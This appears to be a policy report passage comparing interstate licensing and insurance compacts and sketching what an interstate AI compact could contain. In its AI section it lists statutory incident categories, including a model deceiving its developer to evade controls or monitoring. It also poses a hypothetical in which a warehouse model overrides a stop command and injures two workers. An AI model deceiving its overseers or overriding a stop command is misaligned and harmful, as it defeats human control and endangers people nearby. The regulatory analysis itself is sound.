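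If Ohio suspends the nurse's licence or puts the nurse on probation, the nurse loses the right to practise in all other member states until Ohio has removed every restriction. Until Ohio acts, Kentucky's ban applies only in Kentucky, and the nurse could start work in Tennessee the following week unless Tennessee's board noticed the ban and took action itself. Moving to another state would not end an investigation that Ohio had already begun, because Ohio's board can finish it and the new home state will learn the result.

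### Automatic penalties for doctors

A doctor who made the same mistake would hold a full Kentucky licence, so Kentucky could revoke it. Under the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, the revocation would also suspend the doctor's licences in the other member states, including Ohio, for 90 days without a vote by their boards. Those boards use the 90 days to investigate, and each can end its own suspension early.

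If Ohio, the doctor's home state, suspends or revokes the licence, the doctor's other compact licences automatically take the same status. If Ohio later reinstates the doctor, each of the other boards must still restore the licence it issued.

After a reprimand or fine, by contrast, other states' boards can decide how to respond. Under the *Rule on Coordinated Information System, Joint Investigations and Disciplinary Actions* (2023), issued by the medical compact's commission (IMLCC), another board can accept the first board's findings as conclusive and impose the same penalty or a lighter one, bring its own case and impose a heavier penalty, or do nothing.

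| Action | Nursing | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Home state suspends or revokes the licence | Nurse cannot practise in other members until the home state lifts all restrictions | Other compact licences take the same status until each board reinstates its own |
| Home state imposes probation | Same as above | No automatic effect; other boards may act |
| Remote state suspends or revokes permission to practise | Applies in that state only; the home state must consider the case | Other licences suspended for 90 days, unless a board ends its suspension sooner |
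| Deadline for reporting | 15 calendar days | 10 business days, or 5 if the doctor loses a licence |

Under the nursing compact, a dangerous nurse may keep working while the home state decides what to do. The medical compact reduces that risk, but one board's mistake could keep a doctor from working in a dozen states for up to three months. The dentists' compact falls between the two. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's bill to join it, *An Act establishing the dentist and dental hygienist compact* (2025), a restriction imposed by one remote state applies in all remote states for the same period. The dentist can still practise at home unless the home state also acts.

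### What boards tell one another

Nursing boards share information through Nursys, a national database. ICNLCA's *Final Rules* (2024) require them to report a nurse's licence status, final public discipline and any serious open investigation. Anyone can look up the discipline and whether the nurse may practise in other states, but only boards can see that an investigation is open. Before granting a new multistate licence, a board must search the database and contact any other member that is investigating the applicant.

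The medical commission has its own database of doctors who use the compact. Boards must report public complaints and public discipline, but can choose whether to report confidential complaints. They must share an investigation file when another board asks for it. But a board is unlikely to ask for a file it does not know about, so a confidential complaint could easily stay in the state where the patient made it. The nursing compact is stricter, because boards must report any serious investigative information. They must also report that a nurse is in a non-disciplinary monitoring programme, even if their own state's law treats that as confidential.

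Boards can also investigate a doctor together. The lead board can ask the others to interview witnesses or collect records in their own states. If someone refuses to comply with another participating state's subpoena, the local board must issue one on that state's behalf.

States outside a compact have no duty to report discipline to its commission. The physical therapy compact instead relies on therapists to report their own discipline honestly. Those with a compact privilege must report any discipline in a non-member state within two business days, according to PT Compact's *How and when do I self report an encumbrance or adverse action*.

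All these deadlines start when a board acts, so they don't speed up an investigation that has been open for a year.

### Nurses who kept working

ProPublica's 2010 investigation *Troubled nurses skip from state to state under compact* examined discipline under the first nursing compact in Arizona, Kentucky, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia. It found four dozen nurses whose home-state licences stayed clean for months or longer after another member state had barred them.

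A Wisconsin hospital fired a nurse in 2007 for stealing a powerful painkiller and reported him to state regulators and the police. By the time prosecutors charged him six months later, he had used his multistate licence to get a job in North Carolina. The hospital there fired him in April 2008 after he refused a drug test, and North Carolina banned him six months later. Wisconsin did not revoke his licence until January 2009. The nurse told ProPublica that he had checked his licence before applying for the North Carolina job and was surprised to find it still active.

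In another case, the home state apparently knew about the discipline and chose not to act. Texas suspended a nurse in 2006 after she gave a patient an injection too quickly and the patient died soon afterward. She said she had told Iowa's board, which took no action because the rest of her record was exemplary. The board declined to comment.

A better database would probably not have prevented either outcome. Wisconsin's board had known about the thefts from the beginning, and Iowa's board seems to have made a deliberate decision. The first case needed a faster investigation or an emergency suspension, which most but not all states could impose. The second would have needed a rule giving Texas's decision some effect outside Texas.

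ProPublica's cases do not establish how common such failures were. The compact's officials could not have known either, because they did not track how many nurses lost their home licences for misconduct in other states. Ten member states had disciplined three or fewer visiting nurses in a decade, which could mean that visiting nurses rarely caused harm or that boards rarely looked for it.

States outside the compact had similar problems. California discovered that 3,500 of its nurses had kept clean licences after other states disciplined them. The Los Angeles Times' *Hundreds of nurses have been punished by other states* (2010) describes a case in which California's board filed a public accusation nearly two years after North Carolina had suspended the nurse indefinitely. The Los Angeles Times' *Dangerous caregivers not on list* reported that a separate federal database was missing serious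 disciplinary actions against probably thousands of health providers.

The compact did not create these delays, but it could make them more harmful. The head of Alabama's nursing board, which had not yet joined the compact, told ProPublica that a mistake under ordinary licensing affects one state, while a slow member board leaves a nurse free to work in nearly half the country.

### What the second nursing compact changed

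The second compact keeps more high-risk nurses from getting a multistate licence. Applicants must pass the federal background check, have no felony conviction and not be in a monitoring programme for problems such as addiction. A nurse who later no longer meets one of these requirements loses the multistate licence, but the home state can issue a licence valid only in that state. Nurses who held a clean multistate licence in July 2017 did not have to meet the new requirements unless they moved to another state.

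The main gap remains because a remote state's ban applies only in that state, and only the home state can take away the licence. The Wisconsin nurse might be able to do much the same today. He had not been convicted when he took the North Carolina job, so the new felony rule would not yet have applied. Wisconsin's board would have had to report its investigation to other boards, but the hospital could not have seen that report, and he would not have needed to contact North Carolina's board before starting work.

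The best figures on cross-border discipline come from NCSBN, which developed the compact. *A Comparison of Discipline Between Nurses Holding a Multi- or Single-State License* (Zhong, Martin and Alexander, 2022) used 2019 records from Nursys covering more than 4.8 million licensed nurses. That year, boards disciplined 0.11% of nurses with multistate licences, 0.23% of nurses in states outside the compact, and 0.40% of nurses in member states who held only a single-state licence.

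The comparison does not prove that the compact makes nurses safer. The compact excludes many applicants with criminal or disciplinary records, so the remaining nurses are likely to have fewer problems. Some of the excluded nurses get single-state licences instead, which probably helps explain the 0.40%.

Only 155 nurses with multistate licences faced discipline for violations in a member state other than their own. The most common reasons were poor record-keeping (34 nurses), drug-screening violations (20), inadequate care (19) and being unable to practise safely because of alcohol or drugs (19). Zhong and colleagues put the 155 nurses at 0.01% of all those with multistate licences and infer that the compact places no extra burden on boards.

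That percentage is hard to interpret because the database does not record who worked in another state. If only a tenth of multistate nurses did so in 2019, the 155 would be about 0.11% of them, the same as the overall rate for multistate nurses. The study also did not measure how long home states took to respond to a remote state's ban, which was the problem ProPublica had found. Commissions could publish the number of days between the two decisions.

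### When members disagree about what is wrong

Every state treats stealing a patient's painkillers as misconduct, but states disagree about gender-affirming care and abortion. Their disagreement over abortion has grown much sharper since the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs*. Texas bans almost all abortions, while Washington protects access to them. Yet both states have enacted the medical compact's section on discipline, in the Texas Legislature's *Tex. Occ. Code Section 171.010* (2021) and the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 18.71B.100*.

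The compact's main safeguard is its rule that medicine is practised where the patient is. If a doctor licensed in both Texas and Minnesota performs an abortion for a patient in Minnesota, where abortion is legal, only Minnesota's law governs it. IMLCC's *Analysis of Protection of Licensees Under Scope of Practice Provisions* (2023) concludes that the compact protects the doctor from discipline by Texas, even if the patient had travelled from there. This is the commission's own reading, and a court might disagree.

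The harder case is a doctor in Minnesota who prescribes abortion pills by video to a patient in Texas. Texas law applies, so Texas could revoke the doctor's Texas licence. The compact would then automatically suspend the Minnesota licence, even if Minnesota saw nothing wrong with the treatment.

The commission changed its discipline rule in 2022 and 2023 to deal with such cases. A board can now cancel an automatic suspension immediately under its own state's law. Under the earlier rule, in IMLCC's *IMLC Rules Index* (2018), discipline in one state "is subject to discipline" in the others, while under the new rule it only may be a basis for discipline. The commission also narrowed its rule on subpoenas, which used to be enforceable in every member state. The rule now covers only states that have joined the same investigation, and only doctors with compact licences.

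The Minnesota Medical Association supported the first changes but asked the commission to state more clearly that doctors answer only to the law of the patient's state (MMA, 2022). Making these changes by rule also has a weakness, because a commission's rule cannot override the compact, which the members enacted as a statute. The compact still says that one member's subpoena is enforceable in the others, so a state determined to enforce a subpoena could rely on that provision.

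Many states where abortion is legal have passed shield laws, which protect people who provide abortions or gender-affirming care from other states' investigations and lawsuits. New Mexico tried to reconcile its shield law with the medical compact, which it joined in February 2026. According to the New Mexico Legislature's analysis of the bill, the state limits subpoenas that may conflict with the shield law. It will leave the compact immediately if a court finds that a commission rule or decision has changed the definition of unprofessional conduct in a way that conflicts with New Mexico's law. The immediate exit may not be valid, because the compact requires a year's notice to withdraw.

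Newer compacts can address the problem in their main text. The New Mexico Legislature's *House Judiciary Committee Substitute for House Bill 10* (2026) contains a version of the physician assistant compact that forbids subpoenas for evidence of conduct that was lawful in the other state where it occurred, if the aim is to punish the practitioner. A member state could also ignore discipline that another member imposed for conduct the first state would not punish. The state would have to immediately lift any automatic suspension based solely on reproductive or gender-affirming care.

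In the best-known shield-law dispute, Texas sued Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor, in December 2024 for prescribing abortion pills by telehealth to a woman in Texas. A Texas judge ordered Carpenter to pay more than $100,000, but a New York county clerk cited the state's shield law and refused to file the judgment. Louisiana separately brought criminal charges against her over pills sent there, and New York's governor refused to extradite her. New York was not in the medical compact, so neither Texas nor Louisiana could use the compact to affect her New York licence.

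Neither *Dobbs* nor the challenge to an Oregon residency rule that the medical commission cites concerned a compact. The commission cites no case in which a member state disciplined a doctor for care that was lawful where the patient received it, so the compact's protections may not yet have been seriously tested.

### What joint enforcement needs

States in these compacts can enforce one another's decisions because each practitioner holds a permission to practise that a board can withdraw. State AI laws mostly don't require developers to hold a comparable permission. If California fines a frontier developer for hiding a safety incident, it has no licence to suspend, and neither do the other states. The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require before deployment are the closest equivalent. A compact could let members refuse or cancel a statement after serious misconduct, but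 the legislatures would first have to create that power.

Members also need to share facts before they have finished investigating. States could do this for AI without a licensing system. If Illinois had good reason to think a developer had concealed an incident, a compact could require Illinois to tell California and New York within 15 days. The states would need to agree on how to protect trade secrets, and drafters could adapt the confidentiality rules in the medical and nursing compacts. State attorneys general can investigate a company together without a compact, but a compact could require states to share information.

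Finally, members need broadly similar ideas of what counts as misconduct. The three frontier laws probably meet this condition for failures to report an incident or publish a safety framework. The condition would be much harder to meet for chatbots or automated decisions, where state laws differ more. An AI compact could begin with the duties its members' laws already share and let each state disregard other members' penalties for conduct its own law allows.

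Even where members agree, an AI compact should probably not copy the medical compact's automatic suspension. Colleagues can usually see a doctor's patients during a 90-day suspension, but suspending a widely used model in twenty states could disrupt hospitals, schools and businesses that had done nothing wrong. Members could instead accept one state's factual findings as conclusive and each decide on their own penalty, so that a developer would not have to contest the same facts repeatedly.

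## The insurance compact: one product review for many states

The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact is a closer model for AI laws than the nursing and medical compacts, which deal with people. Its commission approves products, and AI laws mostly deal with companies and their products. An insurer can submit a new life insurance policy once and, if the commission approves it, sell it in dozens of states. The compact also led to a court decision that any AI commission with rulemaking power would have to take into account.

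### Why states created it

States regulate insurance, so a life insurer traditionally needed each state's approval for the terms of a new policy. This requirement became a bigger disadvantage after the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, when life insurers faced more competition from banks and securities firms. Those firms could launch a federally regulated savings product nationwide while an insurer was still waiting for state approvals. According to the Insurance Compact's *Position Statement 1-2022* (2022), Congress considered overriding state regulation by offering life insurers a federal charter.

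State regulators had already tried a joint review programme called CARFRA, but fewer insurers used it than they had hoped. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, concluded that differences between state laws were the main obstacle. The compact therefore combined a single review with a single set of standards. A shared filing office for AI might also attract fewer companies than hoped if each state kept its own rules.

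NAIC completed the compact's text in 2003. It would take effect once 26 states had joined, or enough states to represent 40% of national premiums for the products it covered. Legislators were slow to commit to a body that did not yet exist, according to Insurance Journal's *States promise quicker insurance product, filing approval under new system* (2006). Alaska became the 26th state in May 2006, and the commission accepted its first filings in June 2007. Licensure compacts also typically take four years to go from completed text to first use.

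Other insurance compacts have failed. Squire Patton Boggs' *Governance Assessment Report* (2020), which the commission hired the law firm to write, describes a 1996 compact on insolvent insurers that only three states joined. Congress authorised another in 2010, on specialised "surplus lines" insurance, but too few states adopted it.

### From filing to approval

The commission has adopted more than 116 uniform standards for annuities and for life, disability income and long-term care insurance. Each standard sets out what a type of policy must contain and what it may exclude.

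Suppose an insurer wants to sell a new life insurance policy in 30 member states. It first registers with the commission for the year, then submits the policy through NAIC's electronic filing system and names the 30 states. The Insurance Compact's *2025 IIPRC Filing Fee Schedule* sets the annual registration fee at $1,250 to $10,000, depending on the insurer's premium volume, and the standard filing fee at $1,500 if an actuary has to review the policy and $750 if not. Smaller insurers pay lower filing fees, and filings with several components cost more.

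The commission's staff check the policy against the uniform standards, along with its rates where the standards require it. Once they approve the policy, the insurer can sell it in any of the 30 states where the insurer is licensed, without another review by the state.

Insurers can still file directly with a state instead of using the compact, and the state then applies its own product laws, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Delaware The 45th State To Join The Insurance Compact* explains. An insurer can therefore choose whichever set of rules suits it better.

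The commission's authority covers a product's terms, rates and advertising. Each state still licenses insurers, decides which kinds of groups may buy group policies, and polices how companies and their agents treat customers. If an agent in Texas lied to a customer about an approved annuity, Texas regulators would handle the complaint.

States also keep their filing fees. The commission collects them with each submission and passes them on to member states, which have received about $40.8 million since 2007. An AI compact could copy this arrangement so that its members would not lose fee income.

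### Volume, speed and cost

The compact had 48 members at the end of 2025: 46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The Insurance Compact's *2025 Annual Report* lists 291 registered companies, which together collect 85% of national premiums for these types of products. The commission received 1,120 main product filings that year. The report's headline figure of 3,332 also counts extra components that began to carry a fee in 2025.

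Since 2007 the commission has approved about 15,770 products, which it estimates would otherwise have required some 559,600 separate state filings, an average of about 35 per product. The estimate probably overstates the work saved, because some insurers might have filed in fewer states if each had required its own review.

Experienced filers can use an expedited review programme, in which approval took 11.5 business days in 2026, according to the Insurance Compact's *Seven Years of Expedited Review*. For ordinary filings, the Insurance Compact told insurers in an undated notice to plan for 60 to 90 days. In 2025 the commission closed the expedited queue for parts of the year because it had a vacant actuary post and a run of complicated annuity filings.

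The commission lists 19 staff and consultants and spent about $3.6 million in 2025. Insurers' fees cover its costs, and states pay no dues, but the commission took a long time to become self-supporting. It borrowed from the NAIC between 2007 and 2012, began repaying the principal in 2020, and still owed about $1.5 million at the end of 2025. An AI commission would probably need similar help at the start.

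Large states have more influence in the insurance compact than in the licensure compacts. A 14-member management committee runs much of the commission's work, and the six member states with the largest premium volume always have seats on it. Four seats rotate among medium-sized states, and the small states in each of four regions elect one member. An AI compact could use a similar formula to attract California.

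### Opting out and staying out

A member state can opt out of a uniform standard without leaving the compact. Its legislature can do so by statute at any time, and its insurance regulator can do so by regulation but must notify the commission within 10 days of the standard's adoption. The compact text in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Join the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact* includes a presumption that a uniform standard gives consumers reasonable protection, so a regulator needs a good reason to reject one. A state cannot opt out of only part of a standard.

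Ten of the 48 members have a current opt-out, according to the Insurance Compact:

| Product | Members that have opted out |
|---|---|
| Life insurance | None |
| Disability income insurance | Montana, North Dakota, South Dakota, Wyoming |
| Long-term care insurance | Connecticut, Delaware, District of Columbia, Indiana, Montana, New Jersey, North Dakota, South Dakota |
| Certain index-linked annuities | Oregon |

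Some states have reversed their opt-outs. Hawaii and Connecticut each lifted one in 2017, and Arizona passed a law in 2025 to accept the long-term care standards. The option to opt out seems to have kept states in the compact with little loss of uniformity, at least for life insurance.

California, Florida, New York and South Carolina have not joined the compact. According to *A06350*, a bill to bring New York in from the State Assembly's 2023–24 session, the members at the time accounted for about two-thirds of national premium volume.

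An insurer that wants to sell a policy nationwide therefore needs up to five approvals, from the commission and each of the four states. It may also have to write different versions of the policy and launch them on different dates. There seems to be no published estimate of what this costs. But the compact has attracted most large insurers without California and New York, which suggests that an AI compact could be useful without those two states if enough others had AI laws to coordinate. Only three states now have laws on frontier models, and Illinois is the only one of them that belongs to the insurance compact.

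### *Amica v. Wertz*

In January 2014, Amica Life Insurance sold Martin Fisher a $500,000 life insurance policy in Colorado. The policy followed a commission standard that let insurers exclude deaths by suicide for up to two years, but a Colorado statute allowed such an exclusion only in the first year. Fisher died by suicide in March 2015, just over 13 months after taking out the policy. Amica refused to pay the beneficiary, Michael Wertz, and asked a federal court to confirm that it owed nothing.

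The trial court ruled for Amica, though it called the result surprising. On appeal, a federal court asked the Colorado Supreme Court whether the state's legislature could let an interstate commission approve policies under a standard that differed from a Colorado statute. In *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), the Colorado Supreme Court held narrowly that the legislature could not do so if the standard conflicts with the statute and Congress has not approved the compact.

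The court relied on the non-delegation doctrine, which prevents a legislature from handing its lawmaking power to someone else. Under Colorado's version, the legislature can let an agency fill in the details of a statute but not contradict one. The court saw no reason to give an interstate agency more power than a Colorado agency could have. It made no difference that Colorado's insurance commissioner sat on the commission and might have voted for the standard.

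Amica argued that the legislature had kept control because it could opt out. The court replied that an opt-out applies only to the future, so the standard would still override the statute until the legislature acted. The court also doubted that the legislature could always act in time, because a standard might take effect between sessions. Amica cited decisions in which compacts had overridden state law, including *West Virginia v. Sims*, but all of them involved compacts that Congress had approved.

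One reasonable argument against the ruling is that Colorado's legislature itself enacted the compact, which gave the commission's standards the force of law only for policies filed with the commission. The commission also cites two courts that let compacts override state law without congressional consent. But the commission wrote the two-year limit after Colorado had joined, so legislators could not read it before voting, as they can with a compact's own terms.

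Amica and Wertz settled before the federal appeals court could rule. The Colorado decision binds only that state, but other states' courts could follow it. Squire Patton Boggs cites an unconfirmed count of up to ten member states with similar doctrines. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, for example, struck down part of a workers' compensation law in 2017 because it required doctors to use the latest edition of a medical association's guide, whatever that edition contained. A clause in the insurance compact cancels any power that a member's legislature cannot delegate under its constitution, which makes it harder to argue that Colorado broke its contract.

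### How the commission responded

In 2022 the commission formally took the position that Congress had consented to the compact after all. It relied on an October 2006 law that authorised the District of Columbia to join and delegate the necessary powers. If that law counts as consent for every member, the uniform standards have the force of federal law and override conflicting state statutes.

The commission's best precedent is *Cuyler v. Adams*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress had "implicitly reaffirmed" its consent to a prisoner-transfer agreement by adopting it for the District of Columbia. But Congress had also adopted that agreement for the federal government, and an earlier statute had already given express consent. Neither was true of the insurance compact, so the 2006 insurance law could mean only that Congress was willing to let the District join. The courts in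 *Wertz* never considered the argument for implied consent because neither side made it. Amica had told the federal appeals court that the compact neither had nor needed consent.

Asking Congress for express consent would be clearer but riskier. Squire Patton Boggs warned that the request could invite federal interference, and that a refusal could weaken the claim that Congress had already consented.

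The commission also removed the conflict that had caused the case. *Filing Information Notice 2023-1* (Schutter, 2023) describes an amendment from December 2022 that keeps the two-year maximum but applies any shorter limit in state law. Insurers had to use it in new filings from April 2023 and in new sales of older products from October. Minnesota also moved to a one-year limit for policies issued from January 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What You Need to Know* (2023). Under the amended standard, the commission did not need to write another exception.

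An AI commission could easily create the same conflict. Colorado's law on automated decisions gives companies 30 days to explain an adverse decision to the person affected. If a commission standard allowed 60 days, a company that relied on it in Colorado would be in much the same position as Amica. The drafters could let stricter state laws prevail, as the insurance commission now does for suicide exclusions, but each exception would restore some of the variation the compact was supposed to remove.

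### Why insurance is easier to standardise

The commission says its products suit uniform rules because people keep these policies when they move between states, the risks of death and illness that insurers price do not depend on state borders, and the products compete with federally regulated ones.

The first two reasons apply well to frontier models. A developer offers the same model everywhere, and a model that could help someone build a weapon is equally dangerous in every state. These reasons apply less well to chatbots for children or automated hiring tools, where states disagree about what the rules should protect. The third reason applies only loosely, since AI developers do not compete with a federally regulated alternative. But the threat of a federal takeover pushed states to cooperate on insurance, and the threat of federal preemption could push them to cooperate on AI.

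Insurance regulators also started with more legal authority. Insurance laws, unlike the frontier AI laws, already required approval before sale, so the compact only had to pool the states' power to approve products. Congress has also passed no AI equivalent of the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which declared that state regulation of insurance was in the public interest and so supports the view that the compact did not need congressional consent.

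AI models are also harder to review than insurance policies. An insurance policy is a written contract, so a reviewer can compare each clause with a standard, and an actuary can check the calculations. A reviewer cannot learn how an AI model will behave by reading a description of it, and the developer may change the model after approval. A commission could more easily check that a developer's published safety framework includes the required contents, but that would not show that the model was safe.

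Even insurance reviewers struggle with unfamiliar products. Complicated annuity filings in 2025 averaged 12 forms each and took longer than normal to review. The commission has since begun a pilot that lets companies discuss new product ideas with several states before filing, and three frequent filers have joined. Frontier developers might welcome similar talks before a release, but they would probably ask, as insurers have, for assurance that regulators will keep their unreleased products confidential.

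## What an interstate AI compact could contain

As of December 2026, no state appears to have enacted an interstate compact on AI or introduced a bill to create one. Some writers use "compact" more loosely. *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, David Beier's January 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, proposes dividing responsibility for AI between Washington and the states. Beier, a former adviser to Vice President Al Gore, would have the federal government lead on national security, cybersecurity and weapons. States would keep control of data centres and of lawsuits for fraud and negligence. His plan involves no contract between states and no commission. He treats laws like California's SB 53 as temporary, since a similar federal law could replace them.

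The legislators behind the three frontier laws have acted together at least once. In September, Bores, Gounardes and three colleagues (2026) used *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* to ask the leading AI companies to negotiate a common framework, verifiable by outsiders, for pacing development. They did not propose an agreement between their states.

Based on existing compacts and state laws, an AI compact could contain a shared office for incident reports, a single safety filing, recognition of other states' audits, joint investigations, and permission for AI systems to do licensed work. Only the last closely resembles a licensure compact.

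### Where the licence analogy fails

Kentucky bans unlicensed nursing, so an Ohio nurse benefits when Kentucky recognises an Ohio licence. AI developers can usually offer a model in Kentucky without approval, so recognition of another state's approval would not help them unless Kentucky first banned unapproved models.

It is also unclear who would hold the licence. The same frontier model may answer questions in its developer's app, screen job applicants for a company and summarise medical records for a hospital. Regulators would learn little about a particular model by licensing its developer, and little about whether the hospital was using the model sensibly by licensing the model itself. Licensing every deployer would bring in thousands of businesses that had no part in training the model.

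A developer can also update a model at any time after release, whereas a nursing board tests an applicant once and assumes that the knowledge lasts. The three frontier laws require a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version, and they leave each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides which changes are substantial. That may be enough for a publication duty, but a state relying on another state's approval would need to know that its residents were still using the approved version. The compact would therefore have to identify versions and define which changes require a new review.

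Choosing a home state would be harder still. Center Forward (2026) describes California as home to the world's leading AI companies, although Microsoft and Amazon are headquartered in Washington State. If headquarters determined the home state, California would supervise most frontier developers on behalf of every other member. Those members would depend on an agency they neither funded nor controlled, and California does not require audits. If California stayed out, most frontier developers would have no home state in the compact, just as a nurse who lives outside the nursing compact has none.

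An AI compact could have developers file with an interstate commission, as insurers do, and its members could choose a lead state for each investigation. Letting developers choose a home state instead would encourage them to pick a lenient one.

### The three frontier laws compared

A compact on frontier models would have to start from the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the other two states copied the definition almost word for word:

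- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

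The main differences concern deadlines, recipients and duties that only some of the states impose.

| Clause | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
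| Who else may receive it | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Published safety framework | Since 2026 | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
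| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| First yearly summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act, if the standard includes audits |

New York Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The legislature won a 72-hour deadline and a duty that begins as soon as the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the deadline among the law's marked departures from California's. Illinois then adopted the 72-hour deadline. Legislators in both states would probably reject a compact that went back to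 15 days.

The three laws also share two gaps. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalties for not reporting apply only to the large ones. The duty also covers only models above the laws' computing threshold. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents with other models. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, more of the serious incidents could fall outside the laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions of covered models and developers every year, starting by 1 January 2027. A compact commission could use the same recommendations for all its members.

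### A shared office for incident reports

The report is short. A developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it in a plain statement and, on the states' own forms, indicates whether it involved internal use of the model. Under a compact, the developer would submit the report once through a secure website, and it would count in every member state. The office would record the time, send copies to every member's agency and look for patterns, such as two developers reporting the same kind of failure in the same month. It could also warn all the members about a common danger.

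The biggest obstacle is that some state laws limit who may see the reports. California and Illinois each list the bodies that may receive one, and neither list includes another state or an interstate office. New York's office has wider discretion because the New York State Senate text lets it send reports to "other governmental entities". California and Illinois would therefore probably have to change their laws, which they could do by enacting the compact.

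A compact would need a confidentiality clause. All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests, but New York's exemption does not bind an official in Ohio who receives a copy, so each member would have to agree to protect shared reports under its own law. Too much secrecy could also make the reports less useful. CalMatters (2025) notes that the reports California shares with its own legislators may omit whatever companies call trade secrets. If the compact office received similarly edited reports, it might not be able to tell whether two incidents had the same cause.

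Nobody outside the agencies knows how many incident reports to expect. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it covers only a few incidents, the compact's members could have one state's agency run the shared system instead of hiring separate staff.

### One incident under three laws and one compact

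Suppose a large developer in San Francisco supplies a frontier model that controls machinery in an Ohio warehouse. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers find records suggesting that the model overrode a stop command and that two workers were injured as a result. They confirm this on Friday 5 March.

The developer must first decide whether this was a "loss of control" that caused injury, but none of the three laws defines the phrase. The developer might argue that the warehouse's own software failed to pass on the command, and the three states could reach different conclusions.

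If the event qualifies, the developer must report it in all three states, even though nobody was hurt in any of them, because the reporting duties do not depend on where the injury happened. New York's law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois runs from Monday morning, when the engineers had grounds for a reasonable belief. California's 15 days run from discovery. If discovery means confirmation, as Route Fifty's account of the law implies, the developer has until 20 March.

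| Step | Under the three laws | With one compact filing |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the event qualifies | Each state interprets its own law | The office publishes one interpretation |
| Deadline | 4 March at 9 a.m. in New York and Illinois, 20 March in California | 4 March at 9 a.m. |
| Recipients | Four agencies in three states | One office, which copies in every member |
| Emergency notice, if others are in danger | Within 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | No change |
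| Maximum penalties for a first failure to report | $3 million across the three states | No change unless members agree otherwise |

The compact saves the developer little paperwork, since each report needs only a few paragraphs. The public-safety gains are larger. California could learn about the incident 16 days earlier. Ohio, which has no frontier law and would otherwise have no right to a report, would receive one if it joined the compact. Its officials could then inspect other warehouses that use the same model.

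Penalties would still differ. A developer that had already violated each law once could owe up to $7 million for hiding this incident: $1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other two states. One missing report would still violate three laws, so the compact should specify whether each attorney general could seek a full penalty. There is a good case for allowing it, because even $3 million is only 0.6% of revenue for a company at the laws' $500 million threshold.

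The 72-hour deadline should be in the compact itself. If the commission set it by rule, a developer could cite the Colorado Supreme Court's reasoning in *Amica v. Wertz* to argue that a commission cannot override California's 15-day statutory deadline. That objection would be much weaker if California's legislature had voted for the 72-hour deadline.

### A single safety filing

A single filing under a compact would be of limited use to companies, because two of the most important documents, safety frameworks and model reports, don't have to be filed. Developers publish them on their own websites, and one version can serve all three states. The frameworks must cover the same ten topics in each state, from cybersecurity to the risks of a developer's internal use of its models. New York requires more detail and Illinois requires machine-readable summaries, but a developer can meet both requirements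 in the same documents.

The three states' laws duplicate each other in what they require developers to send to the agencies privately. Each law requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A compact could reduce the resulting 12 submissions a year to four. It could also combine the disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require.

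A developer would send the commission its quarterly summary, ownership and contact details, and links to its published documents. Staff would check that the submission was complete, ask for any corrections, and issue a dated receipt that would count as a filing in each member state. The commission could also keep every published framework in a public archive, so outsiders could see what a company had changed or removed.

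Companies might present the receipt as proof that their models are safe, although the staff would only have checked the filing for missing information. The compact should forbid this claim and state that a receipt is no defence if the filing was false. All three laws already prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a false compact filing could violate all of them.

Members could also depart from the common form over time. New York and Illinois each let an agency decide what information a disclosure statement must contain. If New York later added five questions and Illinois added eight different ones, developers would again need separate forms. To prevent this, members would have to agree to add new questions through the commission, or at least to put them in a supplement that did not delay the main filing.

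### Recognition of audits and impact assessments

The three laws already contain a model for recognition. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes their interoperability provisions, which let a developer meet a qualifying federal standard instead of the state's own duty. A state agency first identifies a federal standard that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirements or stricter. A developer then declares that it will follow that standard, and any later failure to meet it counts as a violation of the state law.

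A compact could apply the same procedure to another member's standard. A developer would submit its Illinois audit to a second state that also required audits. If the commission had found the two requirements equivalent, the second state would accept the audit, and the developer would pay for only one a year. The last step of the existing procedure is especially useful because it would let the second state penalise a developer that failed to meet the Illinois standard.

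But mutual recognition of audits would not save developers anything yet, because only Illinois requires them. California and New York both considered mandatory outside evaluation and dropped it before their laws were final, according to CSIS. A pending Michigan bill would require audits. A compact that included recognition might still encourage other states to adopt the Illinois requirement.

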